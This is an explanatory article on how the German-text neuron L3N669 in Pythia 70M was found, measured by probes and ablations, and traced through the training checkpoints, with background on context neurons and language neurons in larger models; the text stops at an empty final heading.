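# The German-text neuron in Pythia 70M and how its contextual n-gram circuit formed

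## The model, its neurons and its saved training history

Pythia 70M is a small language model released in 2023 by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. One of its neurons, number 669 in layer 3, is active on German text. Removing the neuron's signal makes the model worse at predicting German, partly because later layers complete certain German word fragments only when the neuron is active. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced how this arrangement formed during training and found that its parts developed separately early on and connected only later. Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to identify the computations a trained network performs and the parts that perform them. Researchers in the field call a set of such parts, connected by weights, a circuit.

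### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who introduced the models in *Pythia* (2023), took the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from an earlier EleutherAI model. The tokenizer's builders used byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Frequent words therefore became single tokens, while rare words stayed in pieces. Because the collection was mostly English, the tokenizer tends to split long German words into several tokens.

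At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. For example, if the model gives "Parliament" a probability of 0.25 after "the European", and "Parliament" does come next, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.11, and with 0.01 it would be 4.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token, which is roughly where an untrained network starts.

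Researchers usually report the average loss over many tokens, and they often give changes in loss as percentages. Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling it squares the probability of the right answer. If the loss on a token doubles from 1.39 to 2.77, for example, the probability falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. A 100% rise in loss can therefore mean a much larger fall in probability than a reader might expect.

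Training consists of showing the model a batch of text, computing the average loss, and changing all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. This procedure produced whatever parts the model has for handling German, without anyone specifying that there should be a German neuron.

### The path of a token through Pythia 70M

The model first looks up each token in a table that holds 512 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers, called the token's embedding, are the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each position in the text. Six layers then read the stream in turn, and each adds its output to it. The layers are connected only through this stream. After the last layer, a second table turns the stream's 512 numbers into one score per vocabulary token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

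The two tables hold most of the model's parameters. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the model's documentation page, lists 70.4 million parameters in total and 18.9 million outside the tables, so the six layers hold just over a quarter of the total.

Each layer of Pythia 70M has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has eight heads, each of which copies information from relevant earlier token positions to the current one. Heads can't use later positions, because the model must predict the next token without access to it. The feed-forward part processes each position separately and contains the neurons, 2,048 in each layer and 12,288 in the whole model.

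Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write out the feed-forward computation for a whole layer. For a single neuron it comes down to two steps. The neuron's activation on a token is

a = GELU(w · γ(h) + b)

Here h is the residual stream at that position as the layer receives it, and γ rescales it to a standard size. The neuron has 512 input weights, w. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching number in the rescaled stream and adds up the results, so it is large when the stream points in the direction of w. The bias b is a constant that raises or lowers the neuron's activation threshold. GELU leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

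The neuron then adds this to the stream:

a × v

where v is a list of 512 output weights. Once training is over, w, b and v stay fixed and only a varies with the text. A neuron can therefore write in just one direction, more strongly or less strongly. All the information that passes from neuron 669 to the rest of the network at a given token is a single number, and this makes it an unusually easy thing to experiment on: a researcher can overwrite that number and see what happens to the loss.

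For the layer as a whole, leaving out a constant,

new h = h + attention(h) + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₀₄₈v₂₀₄₈

The attention and feed-forward parts both take the same h as input. In many transformers (the family of networks to which Pythia belongs), attention runs first and the feed-forward part takes its result, but Biderman and colleagues ran the two in parallel at every model size because they wanted one design throughout. The common advice was to avoid this below about 6 billion parameters, but they found that their models still performed about as well as OPT models (an open family from Meta) of the same size.

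Neuron 669 is in layer 3, which is the fourth of six layers because the software that Quirke and colleagues used counts from 0. The neuron can respond to the embedding and to whatever layers 0, 1 and 2 have added. Because of the parallel design, it has no access to the output of layer 3's attention heads, and its own output cannot influence anything in layer 3. That output goes to layers 4 and 5 and to the final scores. Through the attention heads of layers 4 and 5, it can also affect predictions at later positions in the text.

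### Neurons that share their work

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being in French or being a past-tense verb. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. Counting features is partly a matter of judgement, since "German" could be one feature or a bundle of smaller ones (German nouns, German verbs, German politics). Gurnee and colleagues think no one can yet show conclusively that a neuron is monosemantic.

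It makes sense to study neurons individually because GELU acts on each one separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to mean something on its own. GELU is not applied to the 512 numbers of the residual stream, so there is no particular reason to expect any one of them to mean something by itself.

Polysemantic neurons are common because a model can use far more features than it has neurons. Superposition gets around this shortage by representing each feature with a combination of neurons and using each neuron in many combinations. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "social security". The phrase means something that neither word means alone, so a model benefits from recognising it, but there are far too many such phrases for each to have its own neuron. In the early layers, they found neurons that respond to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases.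 Several of these neurons together identify the phrase, because the other phrases that activate one of them mostly leave the rest inactive.

Invented numbers can illustrate how a later neuron could detect the phrase from such a set. Suppose three shared neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security", and the later neuron adds them up with a bias of −2. On the right phrase, its input is 3 − 2 = 1, and its activation after GELU is 0.84. On a phrase that fully activates only one of the three, the input is 1 − 2 = −1 and the activation is −0.16, which is close to zero. But some other phrase will fully activate two of the neurons and half activate the third. The input is then 0.5 and the activation 0.35, so the later neuron adds a weakened "social security" signal to a text about something else.

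This error is called interference, and it raises the loss. It is tolerable when features are rare, because two rare features that share neurons seldom occur together. Sequences of tokens, or n-grams, are rare in this way, since there are many of them and each occurs in very little of the text. Gurnee and colleagues suspect from weight statistics that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers relies on superposition much more than the rest. In the middle layers, they found neurons that each seem dedicated to one broad feature, including context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that German n-grams depend on the German neuron because this reduces interference by keeping them from partly activating on other text.

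### Why Pythia suits the question

To study how a circuit formed, researchers need copies of the model saved during training, and it helps to know what text the model had been trained on when each copy was saved. For most language models, neither is public. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia to provide both. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of text, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version were given the same text in the same order, and a released tool reconstructs the exact batch used at any training step.

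The Pile is an 825 GiB collection of text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books and computer code. EleutherAI describes it as an English dataset and Pythia as an English-only model. Biderman and colleagues considered a multilingual collection but decided against it, partly because they did not feel able to vet its quality. Still, the Pile contains proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl) in several languages, and Pythia learned some German from the German text in the collection.

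Quirke and colleagues took their German and English test passages from these proceedings. The passages in both languages cover similar business in a similar register, so a neuron that separates them is probably responding to the language and not the topic. But the results describe only parliamentary German, and the model may have been trained on some of the passages.

Pythia 70M is the smallest of the eight models, and it is weak. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it is right 18.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the 12-billion-parameter version. Its size makes it practical to test every neuron at many points in training, but the findings may not hold for larger models. The 2023 release contains only one training run for each model and dataset. Biderman and colleagues estimated that doing 25 runs properly would cost about 10 million dollars, and chose to train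 one copy of each. The history of neuron 669 therefore comes from a single run, and a second run from a different random start could have gone differently.

### The checkpoints and the learning-rate warm-up

Training took 143,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run used just under 300 billion. The full Pile is 334 billion tokens with this tokenizer, so Pythia 70M was trained on a single pass through roughly nine tenths of it.

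EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the model, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. Ten of them are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and from step 1,000 onward there is one every 1,000 steps. A preliminary version of the suite, now known as v0, lacked the early checkpoints. EleutherAI trained the suite again, saving them this time, and replaced v0 with the retrained models on March 31, 2023. Gurnee and colleagues had done their experiments on v0, so their neuron numbers refer to a different training run.

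Quirke and colleagues give checkpoint numbers but not training steps. If they numbered all 154 checkpoints starting from 0, the most important checkpoint numbers in their paper convert to training steps as follows.

| Checkpoint | Training step | Tokens read so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 512 | 1.1 billion |
| 11 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| 13 | 3,000 | 6.3 billion |
| 20 | 10,000 | 21 billion |
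| 30 | 20,000 | 42 billion |
| 100 | 90,000 | 189 billion |
| 153 | 143,000 | 300 billion |

A chart with checkpoint numbers along the bottom thus stretches out the start of training. The first ten intervals together cover 512 steps, while each interval after checkpoint 11 covers 1,000.

The opening steps also differ from the rest in their learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. During this warm-up, the rate climbs from near zero to its full value. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, argue that this helps because the raw updates are large early in training, and a low rate keeps the resulting changes to the weights small. A warm-up also makes training harder to study, because if a model suddenly improves while the rate is climbing, the cause may be the schedule rather than anything about the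 skill the model is acquiring.

Pythia 70M's learning-rate warm-up lasted 1,430 steps. EleutherAI's published training configuration for the version trained on deduplicated data sets the warm-up at 1% of the 143,000 steps. The learning rate peaks at 0.001, then declines slowly to a tenth of that. According to the documentation, both versions use the same settings. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the Pythia checkpoints, also gives 1,430 steps.

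The learning rate rises linearly during the warm-up, reaching about 36% of its peak at step 512 and about 70% at step 1,000. There are no checkpoints between those two steps, and the first one after the warm-up is at step 2,000. A change that took a few hundred steps near the end of the warm-up would therefore appear only as a difference between two consecutive checkpoints.

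## Context neurons are found in Pythia, May 2023

Quirke and colleagues built on the work of Gurnee and colleagues, who had reported six months earlier, in May 2023, that they had found context neurons in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that match any of more than 100 properties of text. These properties included parts of speech, the occupations of people mentioned in a passage, nine European languages, nine programming languages and nine of the Pile's sources.

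### Why a language might get its own neuron

Superposition is the sharing of neurons between features. Gurnee and colleagues expected context to be an exception, partly because of its importance. Whether a text is in French affects the prediction of almost every token in it, so a model could lower its loss by giving that feature a whole neuron and avoiding interference.

Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share a neuron. In alternating interference, the features never occur together. If feature A gives the neuron an input of 1 and feature B gives it 0.4, the model only has to separate 1 from 0.4, which GELU with a suitable bias does well. In simultaneous interference, the features can occur together, so the input can also be 1.4. The model then has to treat 1 and 1.4 alike, because A is present in both, while treating 0.4 differently, and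 GELU does this badly.

Two different trigrams cannot end at the same token, so trigrams never interfere simultaneously. But a language is present throughout a text, along with everything else in it. If "is French" shared a neuron with another feature that occurs in French text, the two would often be present at once.

Evidence for a language also builds up more gradually. A model can recognise "social security" from two tokens, but it may have to add up many small clues to recognise French, and the result is more like a probability than a yes or no. A weak signal could then mean either slight evidence of French or interference from something else. In the toy-model experiments that Gurnee and colleagues cite, networks fit at most about five graded features into two dimensions, but many more yes-or-no features.

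These arguments made a dedicated neuron plausible but did not guarantee one. Gurnee and colleagues note that even an important feature might share its neuron with a rare feature that seldom occurs with it.

### How a one-neuron probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict some property of the input. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which use at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe for detecting French predicts "French" when a single neuron's activation is above a threshold.

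1. They took 28,084 passages of up to 512 tokens from the European Parliament proceedings, about 14 million tokens in all. Each passage came from a random place in its document, because the opening might give away the speaker's country.
2. They ran the model on each passage, recorded every neuron's activation after GELU, and averaged it over the passage. This left one number per neuron per passage.
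3. They labelled the passages in one language, such as French, as positive and the rest as negative. About one passage in nine was positive.
4. For each neuron, they subtracted its average on the negative passages from its average on the positive ones. They kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences in each layer, which in Pythia 70M is half the layer.
5. They chose a neuron from these and fitted a logistic regression, which converts its activation into a probability that the passage is French. They gave the positive passages extra weight to make up for their smaller number.
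6. They tested the probe on passages that they had not used to fit it.

Averaging a neuron's activation over a passage can identify a French neuron without knowing in advance which French tokens activate it. But the average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, since both have a higher average on French passages. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded the activation on every token for the neurons they studied closely.

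### Precision, recall and F1

They scored the probes with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the passages flagged as French that really are French. Recall is the share of the French passages that the probe flags. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

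Suppose 100 of 900 passages are French, and a probe flags 120 passages as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, its recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and its F1 is 0.82.

Precision and recall are also informative separately. A neuron with high recall but low precision may respond to something broader than French, such as all Romance languages, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

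An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of positive examples in the test. A useless probe that labels every passage German has a recall of 1, because it misses no German passages. If half the passages are German, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If one in nine is German, its precision is 0.11 and its F1 is only 0.2.

Quirke and colleagues used equal amounts of German and English, so a neuron could get an F1 score of 0.67 in their study without recognising German at all. Their test was also easier because a neuron that responded to any language except English would pass it, but would do badly in a test that also included Dutch, Swedish and French. F1 scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

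For the one-neuron probes, the simple subtraction in step 4 worked as well as any other method. Averaged over models and features, it gave an F1 of 0.832 and took about 0.3 seconds. A method designed to find the provably best neuron scored 0.831 and took 53 seconds. Neurons picked at random still scored 0.573, which means that many neurons carry some information about a feature without being dedicated to it.

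### The French, Go and patent neurons

The probes identified neurons that are each active almost exclusively in one context. Gurnee and colleagues describe three in detail: neurons for French, the programming language Go, and documents from the US patent office. Their appendix has 21 more.

To find out what context neurons might be for, Gurnee and colleagues compared their activations on the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but the Go neuron, number 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, is active on it only when the code is in Go. They suggest that context neurons help the model tell apart different uses of the same token.

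They give "die" as another example. It is a verb in English and a common function word in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The token's embedding is the same in all these languages, so the model has to infer the language from the surrounding text. If one neuron indicates that the text is German, later layers can combine its signal with the token and treat "die" as an article.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed nine languages, including German. It mainly discusses French, but its appendix includes a set of language neurons from Pythia 70M. Quirke and colleagues credit this earlier work with finding a neuron that is active on German. Because it used the v0 release, they searched again in the retrained Pythia 70M and found L3N669. Language neurons appeared in both versions, so they are not an accident of a single training run.

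### What happens when the neuron is set to zero

A successful probe shows that a neuron's activation correlates with a feature, but not that the model uses the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that distinguish people by gender, by occupation or by whether they are alive, but removing one of these neurons barely affected the model's ability to classify people in those ways. They suggest that the model had already computed the information elsewhere or that other neurons duplicated it.

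Context neurons passed this test. Gurnee and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at 0 on every token (zero ablation) and compared the loss with that of the intact model. The loss rose clearly in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. In Pythia 70M, removing just one of the 12,288 neurons raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average, a large effect for a single neuron. For example, a loss of 3 per token would rise to 3.24, and the typical probability of the right token would fall by about a fifth.

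Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that setting a neuron's activation to 0 can give the rest of the network an input unlike anything it normally receives. The risk is smaller for a context neuron. When its input is negative, GELU keeps its activation between about −0.17 and 0, so setting it to 0 resembles what happens on text outside its context. Quirke and colleagues instead fixed the German neuron's activation at its average on English text.

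Removing one context neuron from Pythia 6.9B raised the loss by only 0.2%. This increase is 40 times smaller than the one in Pythia 70M, and the 6.9B model has about 43 times as many neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues do not say which neuron they removed from the larger model. In their appendix, the language neurons come from the 70M model, and the neurons for sources of text, such as patents, come from the 6.9B model. The two percentages may therefore refer to different kinds of context, in which case the difference between them may not be due to model size alone.

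There is still good reason to expect single neurons to matter less in larger models, because a model with more neurons can replace one broad neuron with several specific ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters, where a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. But they also found that some contextual features have a dedicated neuron only in larger models.

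### Why one feature per neuron is hard to prove

Gurnee and colleagues believe their context neurons are monosemantic, but some of their results show why this is hard to prove. The French neuron is also active on French names and words closely tied to France in non-French text. Many of the code neurons are inactive on comments, the notes programmers write in a program for human readers. These exceptions make sense, but they mean that "French" and "code" only approximately describe what the neurons detect.

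A neuron may also respond to something so rare that a sample of text misses it. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M is a shared neuron that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". Yet Gurnee and colleagues found that 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of training text were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples could have mistaken it for a neuron dedicated to one German word.

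A high F1 does not rule this out either. One neuron scored above 0.95 at recognising the titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The test compared titles with a random sample of other tokens, and too few of those were in headings for these false positives to lower the score much. Similarly, a neuron that separates German from English in parliamentary proceedings could also be active on something that rarely occurs there.

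### How attention supplies the context

Information about the surrounding text can reach a neuron only through attention. Because of Pythia's parallel design, the earliest neurons that can respond to context are in layer 1.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. Attention runs before the feed-forward part in that model, so even its first-layer neurons can respond to earlier text. An attention head gives each token up to the current one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Gibson showed that the weight on the token at position i is approximately

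weightᵢ = pᵢcᵢ / (p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ)

where p depends on the token's position and c on which token it is. This approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions.

Some heads in the first layer concentrate on nearby tokens, while others spread their attention over a long stretch of text, with weights that decline slowly with distance. Gibson used six of these broad heads. Their denominators are sums of many small terms, so no single token changes them much, and they vary only moderately from one text to another. Gibson therefore measured them on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants.

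This makes the calculation much simpler. The combined contribution of the six heads to the input of a given neuron becomes

p₁s(x₁) + p₂s(x₂) + … + pₙs(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and s(x) is a fixed amount for each token, which Gibson calculated from the model's weights. Each token in the surrounding text raises or lowers the neuron's input by its own amount, scaled by its position.

Sorting the vocabulary by s shows what a neuron responds to without recording its activations on a large collection of text. For neuron 704, the tokens that raise the input most include "favour", "colour", "Labour" and "BBC", while those that lower it most include "favor", "color", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Suppose "colour" has an s of 4 and a positional weight of 0.02, while "Texas" has an s of −4 and a weight of 0.005 because it is further away.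 Together they add 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 to the neuron's input, which favours Commonwealth English. Gibson found hundreds of neurons that respond to context this way.

The method works less well on text with an unusual proportion of very common words, and computer code is an outlier for some of the heads. The analysis is also limited because Gibson fixed the current token as "the". Still, it shows that a neuron can detect a kind of text by adding up small contributions from many tokens. A German neuron could do the same with frequent words such as "und" and "der", although one in layer 3 can also use the outputs of neurons and heads in the three earlier layers.

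### Language neurons in larger models

Most later research has looked at larger models trained on many languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a widely used way to find such neurons. For each neuron, the researchers measured how often its activation is positive in each language, then calculated the entropy of these frequencies, which is low when the activity is concentrated in a few languages. With six languages, the entropy ranges from 0 for a neuron active in only one language to ln 6, or 1.79, for a neuron equally active in all of them.

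In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, this method found 18 French neurons in the first 20 layers and 75 in the next five, so French clearly does not depend on one neuron in that model. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that deactivating a language's neurons makes a model worse at that language.

The exact counts depend on a cut-off, so they deserve some caution. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used the same settings as the 2024 study, including a 1% threshold on the entropy score. Selecting the lowest-scoring 1% will turn up some neurons in almost any model, whether or not they matter to how the model works.

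Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, make a related objection that a neuron can be most active in one language without being important for it. They selected neurons by the effect of intervening on them, using English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Masking the neurons selected for one language reduced performance in that language most and left performance in the others largely, but not completely, intact.

Better selection can also make the effect look more concentrated. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares each neuron's full range of activations across languages, including negative values, instead of counting positive activations. In two multilingual models, the neurons it selected did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language, while performance in other languages held up. The study still describes language-sensitive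 neurons as a small fraction of the total. Larger models therefore seem to use a small share of their neurons for each language, but that can still mean dozens of neurons or more.

Some models and languages do not fit this pattern. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) found a notable absence of language-specific neurons in Chinese Llama, a model for Chinese and English. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) studied 11 programming languages and could not isolate neurons for languages that closely resemble several others. A neuron as specific as the one for Go may therefore be possible only for a sufficiently distinctive language.

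The location of language neurons varies too. Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in the middle layers. The 2024 research on multilingual models found language neurons mostly in the early and late layers, and other researchers suggested that these models convert other languages into an English-like form in between. *Decodable But Not Detachable* found them mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions. These studies used different models and selection methods, so they do not show where to expect a language neuron in a model like Pythia 70M.

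Many researchers now prefer to study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies the entropy score to both these features and neurons. But Arora and colleagues found that neurons can do about as well as these features for tracing circuits. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 100 to 200 neurons were enough to account for how the model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects.

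They also found that a single neuron can still have a large effect in a model of this size. They gave 50 questions to the instruction-following version of Llama, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. A neuron that hardly affects the average loss over whole passages can therefore still determine particular predictions, which is a reason to also measure its effect on individual tokens.

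## The German neuron and what its removal costs

Quirke and colleagues searched for a German neuron in the retrained Pythia 70M by fitting a separate probe to each neuron. For each neuron they collected 10,000 activation values on German text and 10,000 on English text, all from the European Parliament proceedings. They fitted each probe to a random 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000.

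Quirke and colleagues do not mention averaging over passages, so each value was probably the activation on a single token. If so, their test rules out the possibility that the neuron responds only to German nouns, which a test on passage averages could not do. Such a neuron would be inactive on most German tokens, so its recall would be low.

L3N669 had the highest F1 score of all the neurons, at 0.97. About 2,000 of the 4,000 test values were German, so if precision and recall were equal, the probe missed about 60 German values and wrongly flagged about 60 English ones. Some errors are probably unavoidable, since a name or number near the start of a passage gives little indication of the language. Quirke and colleagues got similar results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also accounts for the English values the probe correctly rejects.

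### Fixing the neuron at its English average

A high F1 score does not show that the model uses the neuron. To test whether it does, Quirke and colleagues used a form of mean ablation. They fixed the neuron's activation on every token at its average on English text and measured how much the loss rose. With its activation fixed, the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position, so later layers can no longer use it to tell German from English.

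Setting the activation to zero would remove more than the German signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's average activation is 0.5 on English and 4 on German. Later layers then receive at least a small contribution from the neuron on most text, and their weights and biases may have adjusted to it during training. Zero ablation would also remove this baseline, and that could cause some of the rise in loss. Fixing the neuron at 0.5 keeps the baseline and removes only the difference of 3.5. If the real English average is close to zero, the two methods give nearly the same result, but Quirke and colleagues do not report the average.

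The choice of reference text also matters. With the same invented numbers, the neuron's average activation over equal amounts of German and English is 2.25. Fixing the neuron at 2.25 would leave half of the German signal in place and add a false German signal to English text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in a single property, such as a true statement and a false one. If a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, then fixing it at the value x gives a dose of

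λ = (2x − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its activations on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the activation it has on the other prompt. For a typical token in the invented example, the English average is a dose of −1, zero ablation is about −1.3, and the mixed average is 0. Fixing the neuron at one value removes more of the signal from a German token with an unusually high activation than from one with a low activation. Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose from zero and mean ablation also varied between pairs of prompts in four larger models.

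Even with a well-chosen average, the intervention gives L3N669 its usual activation on English while the tokens are still German and other neurons may still carry information about the language. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that a model may behave erratically in such an unusual state, so part of a measured increase in loss may come from that behavior.

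### The rise in loss on German, and the missing figure for English

In the fully trained model, mean ablation of L3N669 raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. A 10% increase would, for example, raise a loss of 3.0 to 3.3. The geometric mean probability of the correct token would fall from e⁻³·⁰, or 0.050, to e⁻³·³, or 0.037, a drop of about 26%.

Quirke and colleagues also ablated the other neurons that had distinguished German from English well at some point in training. Ablating most of these had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Ablating L3N669 had the largest effect on the German loss.

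The damage is uneven, because certain German word fragments depend on the neuron far more than ordinary German text does. The average rise in loss does not show this. A rise of 0.3 could mean 0.3 on every token, or 3 on one token in ten and nothing on the rest. In the second case, most predictions would be as good as before, but the probability of the right answer on the affected tokens would fall to about a twentieth of its former value.

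Quirke and colleagues don't report how removing L3N669 affects loss on English text. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing a context neuron barely affected other contexts, so the effect on English is probably small too. But a small effect would be weaker evidence in this case, because fixing the neuron at its English average hardly changes its activation on a typical English token. Any increase in loss would have to come from exceptions, such as German names in an English speech. A loss figure for English would still show how much those exceptions matter.

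### Direct and indirect effects

L3N669's output can affect a prediction in two ways. The direct effect bypasses layers 4 and 5, because the output stays in the residual stream until the end, where it contributes to the score of every token in the vocabulary. The indirect effect passes through those layers, which read the neuron's output and may change their own in response.

To measure the two effects, Quirke and colleagues followed a method from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. Let g be the neuron's normal activation on German text and e its English average. Write L(x, y) for the loss when the neuron itself contributes with activation x, while layers 4 and 5 behave as if its activation were y. Then

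total effect = L(e, e) − L(g, g)

direct effect = L(e, g) − L(g, g)

indirect effect = L(g, e) − L(g, g)

L(g, g) is the loss of the intact model, and L(e, e) is the loss after ordinary mean ablation. The other two losses never occur in a normal run, because layers 4 and 5 always respond to the neuron's actual activation. Measuring them requires caching (storing activations during one run) and patching (writing the stored values into another run on the same text).

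To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues took these steps:

1. They ran the intact model on the text and stored the activations of all the later layers.
2. They ran the model again with the neuron fixed at its English average, and replaced the activations of the later layers with the stored ones.

Layers 4 and 5 then contribute exactly what they do in the intact model, so any rise in loss is a direct effect of changing the neuron's own contribution.

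To measure the indirect effect, they swapped the conditions:

1. They ran the model with the neuron fixed at its English average and stored the activations of all the later layers.
2. They ran the model again with the neuron at its normal activation, and replaced the activations of the later layers with the stored ones.

This time the neuron contributes normally, while layers 4 and 5 behave as they do when it is ablated.

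The neuron's direct effect is limited to the position where it is active. Any effect on later positions must go through the attention heads in layers 4 and 5, so it is part of the indirect effect.

Quirke and colleagues found that both effects raised the loss considerably on German text in general. On the selected German word fragments, the increase came mainly from the indirect effect.

### Why the two effects need not add up

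It would be natural to expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total, but losses do not generally behave this way. The reason lies in how the model turns its scores, which researchers call logits, into probabilities. Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. If only two tokens are plausible and the right one leads by d logits, the loss is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

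Suppose the correct token's logit is 2 higher than a competing token's, and the neuron's direct and indirect paths each contribute 1 to that difference.

| Paths left in place | Lead in logits | Probability of the right token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Only one | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Removing either path alone raises the loss by 0.19. These two increases sum to 0.37 (before rounding), but removing both paths raises the loss by 0.57. The extra increase arises even though the paths' contributions to the right token's lead add up exactly in this example, because the loss rises slowly while the token is well ahead and faster as its lead shrinks. Either path can therefore partly make up for the absence of the other.

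The sum can also exceed the total effect. Suppose the lead is again 2, and the direct path raises it by 1 while the indirect path lowers it by 1. Removing both paths leaves the lead unchanged, so the total effect is zero. Removing only the direct path raises the loss by 0.19, and removing only the indirect path lowers it by 0.08, so the two effects sum to 0.11.

The rise of more than 10% therefore cannot be split into a direct share and an indirect share without an arbitrary choice. In the table's example, the direct path accounts for 0.19 if it is removed first and 0.38 if it is removed after the indirect path. Quirke and colleagues measured both effects starting from the intact model, which is a reasonable convention. Their results show that each path matters when the other is working, but not how much of the total arises only when both are removed together.

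### The tokens that the neuron boosts directly

The direct effect also has a simpler description. If v is the list of the neuron's output weights and u is the list of numbers that the model's output table holds for a token, the neuron's direct contribution to that token's logit is

a × (v · u) / s

where a is the activation and s is the number by which the model divides the stream to bring it to a standard size before using the table. McGrath and colleagues show that if s stays fixed, the contributions of all the model's parts to a logit simply add up.

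For direct logit attribution, Quirke and colleagues calculate v · u for each token, which requires only the model's weights. If the result is positive, the neuron raises the token's logit whenever its activation is positive.

They applied this to the 200 most frequent tokens in the German proceedings and the 200 most frequent in the English ones. They left out tokens without letters, such as numbers and punctuation, and tokens that were frequent in both languages. This left 188 tokens for each language. On average, L3N669 strongly boosts the German tokens, while its effect on the English ones is close to zero.

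The difference between the two averages matters more than either average alone, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, if the neuron adds 1 to the logit of "und" and nothing to that of "and", the odds of "und" against "and" rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

This kind of boost reflects how common words are in German, regardless of the preceding words. Because the neuron can write in only one direction, it cannot boost "der" after one word and "die" after another. The boost would still improve predictions if the model had no information about a sentence except that it is in German, because frequent words make up much of any text. Predictions that depend on the preceding tokens have to come from other parts of the model, which may use the neuron's signal.

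The 376 tokens in the comparison are under 1% of the vocabulary, and the averages do not show how much the boost varies between individual German tokens. The calculation also leaves out anything layers 4 and 5 do to counteract the neuron. It therefore supports one explanation of the direct effect but does not show that the explanation is complete.

### What parliamentary text can show about "German"

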